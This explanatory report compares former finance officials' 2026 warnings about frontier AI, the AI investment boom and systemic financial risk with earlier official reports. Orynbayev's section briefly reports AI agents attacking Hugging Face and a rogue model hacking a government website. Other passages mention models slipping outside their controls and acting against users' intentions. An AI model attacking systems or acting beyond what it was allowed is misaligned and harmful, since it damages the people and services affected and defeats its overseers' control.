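# Frontier AI and financial stability: the warnings of former finance officials compared with earlier systemic-risk reports

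## What is systemic risk, and who is responsible for spotting it?

Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep making payments, lending and pricing risk through a shock. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system stops serving the economy, so that wages do not reach bank accounts, sound companies cannot borrow, and buyers and sellers cannot agree what a bond is worth. Banking panics are centuries old, but governments wrote systemic risk into law in response to the crash of 2008, and most of the public bodies that now watch for it date from the few years afterwards.

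In 2026, former heads of finance ministries and regulators, including former US Treasury secretary Hank Paulson, warned that advanced AI could endanger markets and the wider economy. The technology at issue is mainly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies also use these models to build AI agents, which take actions such as placing orders or running code with little human direction. In lending, for example, a model might summarise an applicant's accounts to help a loan officer decide. In "agentic lending", which Tobias Adrian, head of the monetary and capital markets department at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes about in International Banker's *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (2026), the AI system takes steps in the lending process on its own initiative.

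### Shocks and vulnerabilities

The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) distinguishes between shocks and vulnerabilities. A shock is an event that sets off trouble, such as a war, a cyberattack or a sudden fall in share prices. A vulnerability is a feature of the financial system that makes the trouble worse. Shocks are hard to predict, but supervisors can watch vulnerabilities build up and recede, so the Federal Reserve focuses mainly on four of them: asset prices that are high relative to fundamentals, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, heavy borrowing by financial firms, and reliance on funding that investors can withdraw at short notice.

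AI can contribute to both shocks and vulnerabilities. An attacker who uses AI to break into a payment system causes a shock. If many banks depend on one AI provider, that dependence is a vulnerability, though it may do no harm for years. The Federal Reserve also acknowledges that its framework misses some risks because they are too new or too hard to measure, so limited coverage of AI in an official report doesn't show that the risk is small.

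*Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines a disruption to financial services as systemic if it is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production and purchase of ordinary goods and services. The IMF, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), described below, produced the guidance after the crash at the request of the G20, the group of large economies.

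Under this definition, a collapse in an asset's price is not necessarily a systemic event, even if it makes the owners poorer, so that they spend less and the economy shrinks. It becomes one if it weakens banks and other lenders so much that they cut credit. Suppose the shares of AI companies halved. The result might be a painful recession if the owners had bought them with savings, but a financial crisis if they had used bank loans that they could no longer repay. The broader economic harms that people fear from AI, such as lost jobs or lower tax receipts, are also systemic risks in the strict sense only if they reach the financial system and stop it working.

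The IMF, BIS and FSB found that most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic risk, and that some focused on harm to the financial system while others focused on the final effect on the economy. British law focuses on the financial system. *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) explains that the statute defines systemic risk as a risk to the stability of the UK financial system or a significant part of it, wherever in the world that risk begins.

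### How trouble spreads

The most obvious channel is direct lending. If a bank fails while owing money to another, the other bank takes a loss. A chapter of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2010) discusses systemic risk as a product of the web of contracts between institutions. These contracts also let firms share risks that would bankrupt any one of them alone. But Bennett and colleagues note that long or opaque chains of claims make a system more likely to amplify a shock, because each firm knows its own counterparties but not the firms to which those counterparties are exposed.

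Trouble can also pass between firms that have never dealt with each other, if they own the same assets. When one firm sells a bond in a hurry, the bond's price falls, and every other holder is a little poorer. How much this matters depends largely on leverage, the ratio of a firm's total assets, including those bought with borrowed money, to its own money.

Suppose a fund holds 100 of assets, financed with 10 of its own money and 90 of debt. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to its own money, is 10. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98 and the debt is still 90, so the fund's own money drops to 8 and its leverage rises to 12.25, even though it has not bought or borrowed anything. If its lenders or its own rules cap leverage at 10, the fund can now hold only 80 of assets and must sell 18. If those sales push the price down by another 1%, its leverage rises above 10 again and it must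 sell more.

| | Assets | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Prices fall 2% | 98 | 90 | 8 | 12.25 |
| Fund sells 18 and repays debt | 80 | 72 | 8 | 10 |
| Prices fall a further 1% | 79.2 | 72 | 7.2 | 11 |
| Fund sells 7.2 and repays debt | 72 | 64.8 | 7.2 | 10 |

Prices have dropped by about 3% and the fund has sold about a quarter of what it owned. This is a fire sale, meaning forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. The amount a fund must sell equals the percentage fall in price × its assets × (its leverage minus one). In the first round that is 2% × 100 × 9, or 18. The same fall would have forced a sale of only 2 at leverage of 2, and 38 at leverage of 20. Funds with the same leverage and the same assets all have to sell at the same time, so they can't find the buyers they need.

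Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily, are the main worry here. Their leverage has reached its highest level since the data began in 2013, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their leverage that autumn had helped push up the interest rate on French government bonds, which rises as their price falls. This fire-sale dynamic did not become a systemic event, since little of the trouble reached other markets.

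A loss of confidence can start even more easily. Many financial firms promise to return money at short notice but invest it in things they cannot sell quickly. A depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, and if enough depositors do so, a firm that could have met its obligations over time runs out of cash. The Federal Reserve points out that the firm may then have to sell assets at fire-sale prices, so runs and fire sales can cause each other. Runs have also become faster. Stanford University's *Experts explore AI's financial impact beyond the soundbites* (2026) reports that at a forum in May 2026, former Federal Reserve governor Randal Quarles attributed the near-overnight collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 partly to modern communications, which had spread panic many times faster than ever before.

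All these channels carry financial losses, but a financial system can also fail because the services it depends on stop working. Bennett and colleagues count cyberattacks and breakdowns at outside suppliers among the sources of systemic risk, and say such a breakdown may start a crisis or deepen one already under way. To judge how much a failure matters, it helps to ask whether another firm or service could do the same job, which the IMF, BIS and FSB call substitutability. By this measure, a large lender with many rivals may matter less than a small company that settles everybody's trades.

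### Who watches, and with what powers

In the example, the fund that sold 18 behaved prudently, and a supervisor concerned only with that fund would have approved. But the sale harmed other holders, and a single firm has little reason to consider such harm. Macroprudential policy therefore sets rules to protect the whole financial system, not only each firm. One such rule is the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion of their own money that banks must build up when risks are growing and may draw on when losses arrive. Another is a British limit on the share of new mortgages that lenders may grant at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more, since a large number of these loans might endanger others even though a single one does not.

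Internationally, two bodies are responsible for spotting systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together the financial authorities of the major economies and reports to the G20, but it cannot compel its members to act. The IMF surveys the world's markets in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, normally twice a year. In 2009, the G20 also assigned the two a joint "Early Warning Exercise" (Kranke, 2018). Both have turned their attention to AI. The FSB's chair discussed it in a letter in August 2026, and at a meeting in Basel that November the members voiced concern about the rapid growth of debt behind AI investment, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

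The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the European Union's financial system. It issues warnings and recommendations, and the authorities that receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not.

Britain's Financial Policy Committee, part of the Bank of England, has stronger powers. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee* page, the committee can give the country's financial regulators binding directions on certain matters, such as how much of their own money banks must hold. It can also make recommendations that those regulators must either follow or publicly explain rejecting. The Bank lists emerging risks, including those from technology, within the committee's three priorities for 2026 to 2029.

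The American counterpart is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which Congress created in 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the federal financial regulators. The council is not a regulator and mostly makes recommendations. It can place an individual nonbank (a financial firm that is not a bank) under Federal Reserve supervision, but no firm has that status today. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the council had used its formal power to recommend reforms to an agency once in 15 years. The Government Accountability Office's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) concluded that nonbinding recommendations did not match the council's mission of responding to systemic threats.

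FSOC's idea of financial stability has also changed. In a letter that opens FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the serving Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, notes that the 2010 law never defined the term. He argues that stability also depends on economic growth and on "economic security", meaning secure domestic production and access to resources. In September 2025, his deputy assistant secretary for the council, Christina Skinner, told members that analysts had put too much effort into building "the perfect levee" and that trying too hard to counter financial cycles produces bloated regulation, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). On this view, a safety rule can threaten stability if it slows growth.

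This affects how to read the council's output. The Congressional Research Service notes that the council's priorities in practice follow those of its chair; climate change has come and gone from its agenda under the past three secretaries. So a lack of alarm from FSOC is only weak evidence that a risk is small. The US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that Treasury staff described the system as resilient at the council's meeting on 29 September 2026. Two months later the Bank of England also called the UK system resilient, but it warned that AI financing was linking markets and making it more likely that several weak points would fail at once.

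### Former officials and official reports

In this report, a former finance official is someone who used to lead or help lead a finance ministry, central bank, financial regulator or international financial body, or advise a government on economic policy. A systemic-risk report is a published assessment, by an official body or a commissioned panel, of what could destabilise the financial system. The two differ in standing, which gives each some advantages over the other.

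An official body has a legal duty to look for threats and can see things that outsiders cannot. FSOC can have its research office require large banks to hand over information. *Title 12, Banks and Banking*, of the US Code requires the council to keep that information confidential. Its members also take part in closed exercises. In June 2025 American agencies rehearsed their response to a hostile state's cyberattack on two large banks, a payments clearinghouse and a central counterparty, which is a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. Former officials have no such access, and what they learned in office goes out of date. No one has to respond to their advice, whereas a British regulator that rejects a recommendation from the Financial Policy Committee must explain why.

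Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones. FSOC's ten voting members approve its annual report, so the text is unlikely to be bold. Central bankers are also restrained because saying publicly that a particular market is close to panic may start the panic. They also tend to recommend measures that existing institutions already have the power to take. Former officials can call for new laws or institutions, and can say that current policy is wrong without contradicting a colleague.

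Both a serving and a former official spoke at the Stanford University forum. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said that "the urgency is real" and listed dangers from AI-driven trading, data-centre debt and cyberattacks, but she also described how the Federal Reserve was using AI to improve its own monitoring. Michael Hsu, who was acting head of the US national bank regulator until 2025, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, would make attacks "very, very easy" for criminals. He thought that better coordination among regulators might have to wait for a real incident, "which will happen". A serving bank regulator would be unlikely to say that in public. The two differed only in degree, though, since Cook was not complacent, and Hsu's bluntness does not make him right. Some former officials also have new employers whose interests readers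 may want to know about. Quarles, for example, now chairs a wealth manager.

Neither kind of warning has much effect unless somebody acts on it. Bennett and colleagues say that a public warning from the Financial Policy Committee is sometimes enough to make private firms reduce their risks. But they add that warnings before 2008 were not always enough, which is why Parliament gave the committee the power to act as well as to warn.

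## What have former finance officials warned about?

Former finance officials have mostly warned about AI one at a time. Their closest thing to a joint statement is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a short declaration that four economists organised and released on 13 July. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported close to 2,000 signatories two days later. They include Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Gita Gopinath, formerly second in command at the IMF. The Decoder also names Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crash, as a signatory.

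The signatories write that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention mass job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity, and they ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". They write nothing about banks, markets or debt. Bernanke's signature is therefore evidence that he expects AI to matter a great deal, but not that he expects a financial crisis.

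Axios says the statement drew broad agreement because it is "tight and vague". John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He wrote that nobody steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. His objection is fair to the statement, which names no policy, but it is weaker against the individual warnings. Most of those do name policies, some of which would only gather information.

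A second group of former officials did write about financial stability, but they focused on nonbanks. Agustín Carstens, a former head of the BIS, and Klaas Knot, a former chair of the FSB, led the Group of Thirty's *Nonbank Financial Intermediation and Financial Stability* (April 2026). They put nonbanks' assets at $260 trillion and asked in their subtitle whether "a perfect storm" was forming. Nonbanks are relevant to AI because they lend to the companies that build data centres. But only individuals spelled out how AI itself might endanger the financial system.

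### Paulson's case for intervention

Hank Paulson, who was Treasury secretary when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, now heads the Paulson Institute, a think tank. He wrote an article for the Financial Times that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic on 1 December 2026 as *النظام المالي الأمريكي لا يواكب الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("The American financial system is not keeping pace with AI"). He expects AI to make the United States richer and more competitive, but he warns that it is developing faster than the government can understand or regulate it, and that American markets and their regulators were not designed with it in mind. Since updating them will take time, he wants the government to start now.

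Paulson offers two pieces of evidence that the system is fragile. The first is a run of recent outages at financial institutions, transport operators and other essential services, which he takes as a sign that connected infrastructure breaks easily. He expects such disruptions to grow as AI advances. The second is that large financial institutions can pay for sophisticated defences, but smaller banks, hospitals and telecoms operators in the same economic system often can't. An attacker who cannot get into a large bank might therefore disrupt it through a weaker company it relies on.

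Paulson names no outage and does not claim that AI caused any of them. Complex systems failed long before AI, and an outage caused by a botched software update exposes the system's weak points but provides very little evidence about AI. The prediction that AI will make such events larger would be stronger with evidence that AI helps attackers more than defenders, or that companies are building it into critical systems faster than they can test it. Paulson may well have such evidence in mind, but he doesn't present it.

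His other piece of evidence is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Weaknesses at one bank unsettled the wider system because banks were financially connected and people lost confidence quickly, and he concludes that every financial institution is exposed. The case supports part of his argument. Few people would have listed this bank among the institutions that could endanger the country, yet the American authorities invoked a legal exception for systemic risk to protect its uninsured depositors. This clarifies his phrase "smaller banks of systemic importance", which looks odd at first. But AI had no part in the failure. The bank had lost money on bonds when interest rates rose, and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The episode shows how trouble could spread after an AI-related shock, but not how likely such a shock is.

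Paulson would start by requiring AI developers and the operators of critical infrastructure to report the first sign of a security breach, of dangerous behaviour by a model, or of a system slipping outside the controls set for it. This is the easiest of his proposals to defend against Cochrane, because a government that doesn't know what it is doing has good reason to gather information. But the rule would be hard to draft, since "the first sign" of dangerous behaviour could mean almost anything. If the rule is too broad, officials will get more false alarms than they can handle, and if it is too narrow, companies will be able to decide what counts.

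Paulson also wants regulators and the leading AI companies to devise a certification system to decide whether, when and how a new model may be released or used. This goes much further than a reporting rule, which leaves the decision to the company and only keeps the government informed, because certification could give the government a veto. He admits that it will be hard, because regulators are still building up technical skill. For some years they would depend on developers to explain the products they were meant to judge.

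Certification has another weakness. He notes that much of the world can use cheaper open-source models, which anyone may download and run. American certification could stop a bank from adopting an unsafe system and delay the release of a dangerous American model, but it could not keep attackers from using comparable foreign models. He next proposes giving smaller banks, internet and telecoms networks, airlines, hospitals, and power and water utilities access to shared cybersecurity tools, technical help and emergency response. Because certification has this limit, the proposal is more important than its place in the list suggests. It would help whoever built the attacker's model, and also if an ordinary mistake caused an outage.

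In the second half of the list, Paulson asks regulators to examine circular financing, in which AI suppliers invest in or lend to their own customers. He also wants them to look at links to private credit, flexible non-binding contracts, and off-balance-sheet commitments, which are obligations a company can leave out of its main statement of what it owns and owes. Non-binding contracts matter because a data-centre builder may borrow on the strength of a customer's promise to rent the building. If the customer can walk away, the lender is taking more risk than the contract's headline value suggests.

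Paulson thinks current disclosure rules are inadequate and the danger probably extends beyond individual firms. He says disclosure alone does not remove systemic risk, so regulators should be ready to tighten limits on risky financing deals and public share offerings. His reasoning is sound, since full disclosure would not stop a fire sale.

His last request is for the government to help keep the country competitive. He fears that America may fall behind China if chips remain so expensive that many American companies cannot afford the latest business software. This concern is closer to what Bessent, the serving Treasury secretary, calls economic security, and has little to do with the financial system's ability to withstand a shock. The request is also in tension with the rest of his list, because cheaper chips would help the companies that buy computing power but reduce chipmakers' earnings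 and the resale value of chips that lenders have already financed.

To do this, Paulson would expand the government's new Superintelligence Task Force into an urgent national effort centred on the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the financial regulators and the national security agencies. Companies would help the executive branch identify risks and develop solutions, and the government would then direct the work. He says Congress cannot do this alone. But a binding duty to report, or a power to block a model's release, would probably need legislation, and he doesn't explain how the executive would get it passed.

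### Gensler's forecast

Gary Gensler, who chaired the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under President Biden, made a more definite prediction. He told CNN on 16 November 2026 that AI is "already a bubble". *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he expects a downturn to begin before the November 2028 presidential election, and that he said "the only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic". According to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, he may be the most senior former US federal regulator to have warned publicly of an AI-led recession.

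Gensler argues from history that capital markets pay for a new technology's infrastructure before the revenue arrives, as they did for electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. At some point growth levels off, and then investment shrinks and investors revise what the companies are worth. This can happen even when the technology is useful. Electricity and the internet both turned out to be worth far more than sceptics thought, but many of their early investors still lost their money.

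Former SEC head Gensler warned that too much money is going into AI infrastructure too fast, according to Коммерсантъ's *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026). He cited investment of about $800 billion a year and a fivefold increase in spending by large technology companies between 2023 and 2026. That increase amounts to about 71% a year. If AI infrastructure spending as a whole grew at that rate for another two years, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2028, so some slowdown looks very likely, whatever one thinks of AI.

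But slower growth in spending would not necessarily bankrupt anyone. If spending grew by 10% instead of 71%, chipmakers would still sell more than the year before, though their shares might fall sharply because investors had paid for faster growth. Gensler's forecast of a bust requires either that spending shrink or that borrowers have debts they can repay only if growth stays fast. He believes the second is true. 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026) reports him as saying that spending on data centres and chips has outpaced profits, that circular financing and off-balance-sheet deals hide how much lenders stand to lose, and that history will show they lent too much too quickly.

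He expects the first companies to fail to be "neoclouds", which borrow heavily to rent out computing power to AI developers. The large technology companies will probably survive. Suppose a neocloud collects 100 a year in rent and must pay 85 in interest, loan repayments and electricity. If rents fall by a fifth, to 80, it can no longer pay its bills. A large technology company that bought the same chips with its advertising profits would lose income but stay in business. The leverage problem is the same as before, except that the losses come from falling rental income instead of falling bond prices.

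Gensler compares the downturn he expects to the one that followed the dot-com crash, and thinks it would be milder than 2008. Some of the coverage left out this qualification. Wilkins's headline refers to "Economic Catastrophe", while The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026) is closer to his view. The dot-com crash destroyed a great deal of wealth and a mild recession followed, but American banks kept lending. If Gensler is right about the scale, the result would be a painful recession but not necessarily a systemic event. Lenders' hidden exposure could make it systemic, and Gensler says nobody can see how large that exposure is.

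The date is the weakest part of Gensler's forecast. Past booms do suggest that investment eventually overshoots, but they lasted very different lengths of time, and his figures give no reason to single out the 2028 election. He seems to know this, since he compared the downturn to a distant storm whose timing and strength he could not predict. His advice that ordinary people start "battening down the hatches" is better supported than the deadline.

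Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, disagrees with the diagnosis. 财联社 reports that he considers the recent fall in AI shares a correction and calls the market a "self-correcting bubble", because worry about high prices helps keep them from rising too far. He adds that chipmakers' shares are cheaper relative to their profits than the market as a whole, unlike during the "irrational exuberance" of 1999 and 2000.

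Yardeni's argument is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks investors are irrational, but a weaker answer to Gensler. Chipmakers' profits are high because their customers are spending so much, and Gensler claims that this spending will fall. A share priced at 20 times profits looks cheap, but if profits halve, the same price is 40 times profits. Yardeni is also talking about share prices, whereas Gensler is worried mainly about loans, and nervous shareholders do little to correct a loan that someone has already made.

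Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist and former chief economist of the IMF, is among those who share Gensler's view. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's current managing director, partly shares it. She said in the same week that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that a wobble could cause trouble for financial stability. Gensler's forecast also differs in focus from the AI paper he co-wrote in 2020, which dealt with how financial firms use the technology, not how investors pay for it.

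### Private credit

A year before Gensler's interview, Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers, asked six experts whether a crisis was coming. In *Will 2026 Bring Financial Crisis?* (Admati, Allen and colleagues, 2025), they disagreed about how close one was but mostly worried about borrowing outside the banks. One of them, Simon Johnson, another former chief economist of the IMF, wrote with Corey Klemmer about private credit.

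Johnson and Klemmer do not mention AI, but they ask the questions that Paulson and Gensler leave unanswered. They ask how much the riskiest private credit funds lent relative to their borrowers' own money, how much those funds borrowed themselves, and whether the credit ratings of the funds and their assets would hold up in hard times. The most important question, in their view, is whether the failure of a private credit fund would impose large losses on one or more of the banks at the centre of the system. They say that rules written after 2008 pushed risky lending out of the banks, and that the big banks then regained exposure to it by lending to the funds. They do not claim to know the answers, and write that "we are not there yet".

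Three other contributors to the collection did discuss AI. Jayati Ghosh wrote that financial assets were "massively overvalued" because of highly leveraged investments in AI and cryptocurrency, with much of the borrowed money coming from nonbanks. Erin Lockwood pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which was to pay for data centres full of Nvidia's chips. She wrote that much of the credit for AI comes through unregulated vehicles designed to keep debt off companies' balance sheets, and put the ties between such lenders and conventional banks at $1 trillion. That figure covers the whole sector, not just its lending to AI companies, so it is at most an upper limit on what banks could lose through that lending. Hilary Allen was more concerned about the financial system's growing dependence on shared cloud computing and about American regulators, who were loosening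 limits on leverage and losing staff.

### A Department of AI

Yerbol Orynbayev starts from the same boom but thinks it will end for a different reason. He sees a danger that AI systems will misbehave so publicly that they scare investors. Orynbayev was deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan from 2007 to 2013, including during the financial crisis, and later advised its president on economic policy.

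Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, begins with how much the American economy now depends on AI. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft invested $400 billion in data centres in 2025. (Gensler's $800 billion for 2026 covers AI infrastructure more widely, so spending did not necessarily double.) Such investment supports growth and share prices while investors are optimistic, but he argues that several events have damaged their trust. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A rogue model hacked an Australian government website. Then Anthropic warned, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that AI may pose an "existential" risk to humanity. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face, he writes, could be "the final push" that makes investors leave en masse.

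The Trump administration responded by appointing an "AI czar", a single official to oversee AI. Orynbayev thinks one person is not enough and proposes a full government department on the scale of the Department of Energy, with separate agencies under it. The department would make sure that clear, risk-based rules were in place before a company released a model. Afterwards it would audit companies, examine their governance and fine those that broke the rules. Its staff would also work closely enough with the industry to draft new legislation faster. He expects companies to welcome this because their chief executives want to know what they may and may not do.

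His account of how the damage would spread needs some correction. Selling a share, unlike withdrawing a bank deposit, takes no cash out of the company, because another investor pays for the share. An exodus of shareholders would make people poorer, but it would harm AI companies indirectly, by making it expensive or impossible for them to raise new money. That is a real danger for a firm that spends more than it earns, and a much smaller one for Microsoft or Alphabet.

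The evidence is also weaker than the list of incidents suggests. Orynbayev reports that the stock market was reaching record highs in October, after both hacks and the warning in Anthropic's filing. Chip shares had had a turbulent year, and public opposition to data centres was growing, but he does not show that any of these incidents moved prices.

Orynbayev's remedy could also damage the trust it is meant to build. He wants the department to enforce transparency, but one of his examples of damaged trust is Anthropic telling prospective shareholders about a risk. A department that published every failed audit might similarly hurt confidence in the whole industry. The strongest reply is that bad news does less damage when it comes early and someone is plainly dealing with it. That is often true in banking, but it depends on the department being competent, which Orynbayev largely takes for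 granted. The case for the department is stronger if it rests on preventing harmful incidents than on keeping share prices up.

### The dissent: jobs before banks

Martin Neil Baily and Lenny Mendonca think the discussion of AI and financial stability focuses on the wrong problem. Baily chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from 1999 to 2001, and Mendonca was chief economic and business adviser to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. In *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026), they accept that AI could threaten the financial system but argue that regulators already know how to handle such a threat, whereas nobody has a comparable plan for workers.

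The former officials write that the AI industry resembles finance before 2008 in that a few firms dominate it, the firms are deeply entangled, and much depends on single points of failure. They cite figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that put the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 88% of the market for large language models sold to businesses. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and an earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024 briefly interrupted production.

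Mendonca and Baily are calmer than Paulson because, after the crash, regulators identified the institutions whose failure would be catastrophic and made them hold enough loss-absorbing capacity to fail safely. This capacity is shareholders' money and long-term debt that the authorities can write down, so that investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. They concede that an AI company cannot insure against an outage by holding more capital, but think the same logic can be adapted.

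Mendonca and Baily would have regulators first identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chipmakers that have become critical to finance. The FSB said in October 2025 that its members' monitoring was still at an "early stage" because they lacked data and common definitions. The critical providers would then have to prove that they had backup systems and that customers could switch to a rival in practice. Banks would face limits on their dependence on any one provider, much as they now face limits on lending to any one borrower. Finally, regulators would run stress tests in which a cloud provider failed, a regulator cracked down on a dominant model, or a political conflict cut off the supply of chips. Firms that use AI in critical functions would have to show that they could cope with such events.

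This is the most practical programme that any of the former officials has proposed, since each part extends something financial regulators already do. The optimism behind it is less well supported. Mendonca and Baily cite a sharp fall in American bank failures as proof that the post-2008 approach works. But the fall is weak evidence for the rules on loss-absorbing capacity, because most American banks that fail are small and those rules apply only to the very largest. They did not cover Silicon Valley Bank, the example Paulson uses.

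Limits on dependence may also be harder to apply than limits on lending. A bank can spread its loans among thousands of borrowers, but if three companies supply 88% of the market, it has few alternatives, and the three may rely on the same chips. More importantly, Mendonca and Baily's reassurance is conditional. They say the risk is manageable "if regulators act with the appropriate urgency". Paulson could agree and still be alarmed, because he complains that regulators are not acting urgently.

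On jobs, they first cite changes at individual companies. IBM has replaced hundreds of human resources staff with AI, which now handles 94% of the department's routine tasks. Salesforce is hiring fewer engineers and customer service staff, and Shopify's managers must show that AI cannot do a job before hiring for it. They also cite two forecasts of much wider change. The World Economic Forum expects disruption to 39% of workers' core skills by 2030, and the consultancy McKinsey, where Mendonca is a senior partner emeritus, thinks that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060.

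None of these numbers is an estimate of lost jobs. A worker whose skills are disrupted may learn new ones, and a job that loses half its activities may gain others. The company examples show that some employers are already replacing people, but hundreds of posts at IBM are far too few to amount to a national problem. The case for putting labour first depends less on these figures than on the difference in preparedness, and Mendonca and Baily are persuasive on that point. For workers, they propose retraining, employer involvement, broadband access and digital literacy. They acknowledge research from Harvard's Kennedy School which found that people who retrain for occupations exposed to AI can end up earning considerably less, though they point to Denmark and Singapore as countries where training has worked. Their account therefore suggests that the remedies for labour disruption are less reliable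 than those for financial risks, even though they consider labour disruption the larger problem.

A large enough shock to employment would also test the financial system. People who lose their jobs miss mortgage payments, and if enough of them do so at once, banks take losses. The two dangers are therefore not entirely separate, although Mendonca and Baily treat labour as an alternative to financial risk.

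### Where the warnings conflict

Paulson and Gensler agree most closely about debt. Both think circular deals and off-balance-sheet commitments hide who would bear the losses from a bust. Johnson and Klemmer say much the same about private credit in general. Mendonca and Baily also want more disclosure, but about dependence on suppliers rather than about loans.

The officials' warnings differ on what happens if AI succeeds. Gensler warns of a recession if revenue arrives too late to repay what companies have spent, so rapid progress in useful AI would make that recession less likely. The same progress would worsen the cyber risks Paulson describes and bring forward the job losses that worry Mendonca and Baily. If AI took over much office work, data centres would be unlikely to stand empty. But workers could still face a recession first and automation afterwards if lenders stop lending a year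 or two before the technology becomes profitable.

The certification Paulson proposes could delay the release of new models, and with it the revenue that AI companies need to pay their debts. That isn't a decisive argument against certification, since helping a neocloud meet its interest payments would not justify releasing a dangerous model. But adopting all of Paulson's proposals would slow the industry's income while tightening its access to credit, and he does not discuss how a regulator could do both without setting off the bust he wants to avoid.

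They also differ over who should be in charge. Orynbayev's proposed department would need an act of Congress and years of hiring. Paulson would build on an existing task force, and Mendonca and Baily would rely mostly on financial regulators. This last approach is probably the quickest, but it would reach AI companies only to the extent that banks depend on them, and it would do little about a model that attacks a hospital.

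None of the former officials estimates how much banks would lose if AI borrowers defaulted. Gensler and Orynbayev give figures for the size of the boom, and Mendonca and Baily for how concentrated the suppliers are. Paulson gives no figures. Gopinath has estimated what a crash in share prices would cost shareholders, which is much easier to calculate because share prices are public and the terms of private loans are not.

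## What did earlier systemic-risk reports say, and how do the new warnings differ?

Official bodies began writing about AI and financial stability nine years before Paulson's article. By the end of 2025 they had described most of the dangers that former officials raised in 2026, including AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' intentions. The official bodies had paid much less attention to the AI industry's debts. Their remedies dealt mainly with how financial firms use AI rather than which models developers may release.

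### Early concerns about machine learning

The Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) uses "AI" mostly to mean machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and improves with experience. Lenders were using it to score loan applicants, and hedge funds were using it to look for trading signals. Specialists from central banks and regulators, led by John Schindler of the Federal Reserve, wrote the report. They had almost no data on how widely firms used the technology, so they relied on existing research, conversations with companies, and two workshops attended by people from 18 firms and industry groups.

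The earlier reports warned first that a few technology companies might come to provide AI to much of the financial sector. Such a company could become as important as a large bank while remaining outside financial regulators' reach.

Earlier reports also warned that AI could connect institutions that looked independent. If many firms relied on the same data and algorithms, a shock could hit the group "as if it were a single node". Suppose 100 lenders each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging a recession. If their models are independent, about five will probably misjudge it, and the rest can keep lending. If all 100 use the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all misjudge it and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of mistaken lenders is five in both cases, but only the shared model creates a real chance that lending stops altogether.

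Firms could end up in this position even while trying to be original. Hedge funds want strategies whose returns do not move with everyone else's, but when an algorithm finds one, others copy it. Once enough money follows the strategy, its returns start to move with everyone else's.

Another concern was that many of the models reached their answers in ways nobody could explain. The FSB noted that firms had trained many of them while markets were calm. A model trained without data from a crash may give bad advice in one, and staff who do not understand the model may not notice in time. Firms could also use AI to meet safety rules with as little of their own money as possible, which would increase their leverage.

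The FSB did not treat any of this as inevitable. AI might also make trading strategies more varied, and another FSB group had found no evidence that automated investment advisers were converging on the same portfolios. The FSB recommended monitoring, careful testing, and staff who could audit the models. These remedies were modest, but it had little evidence to support stronger ones.

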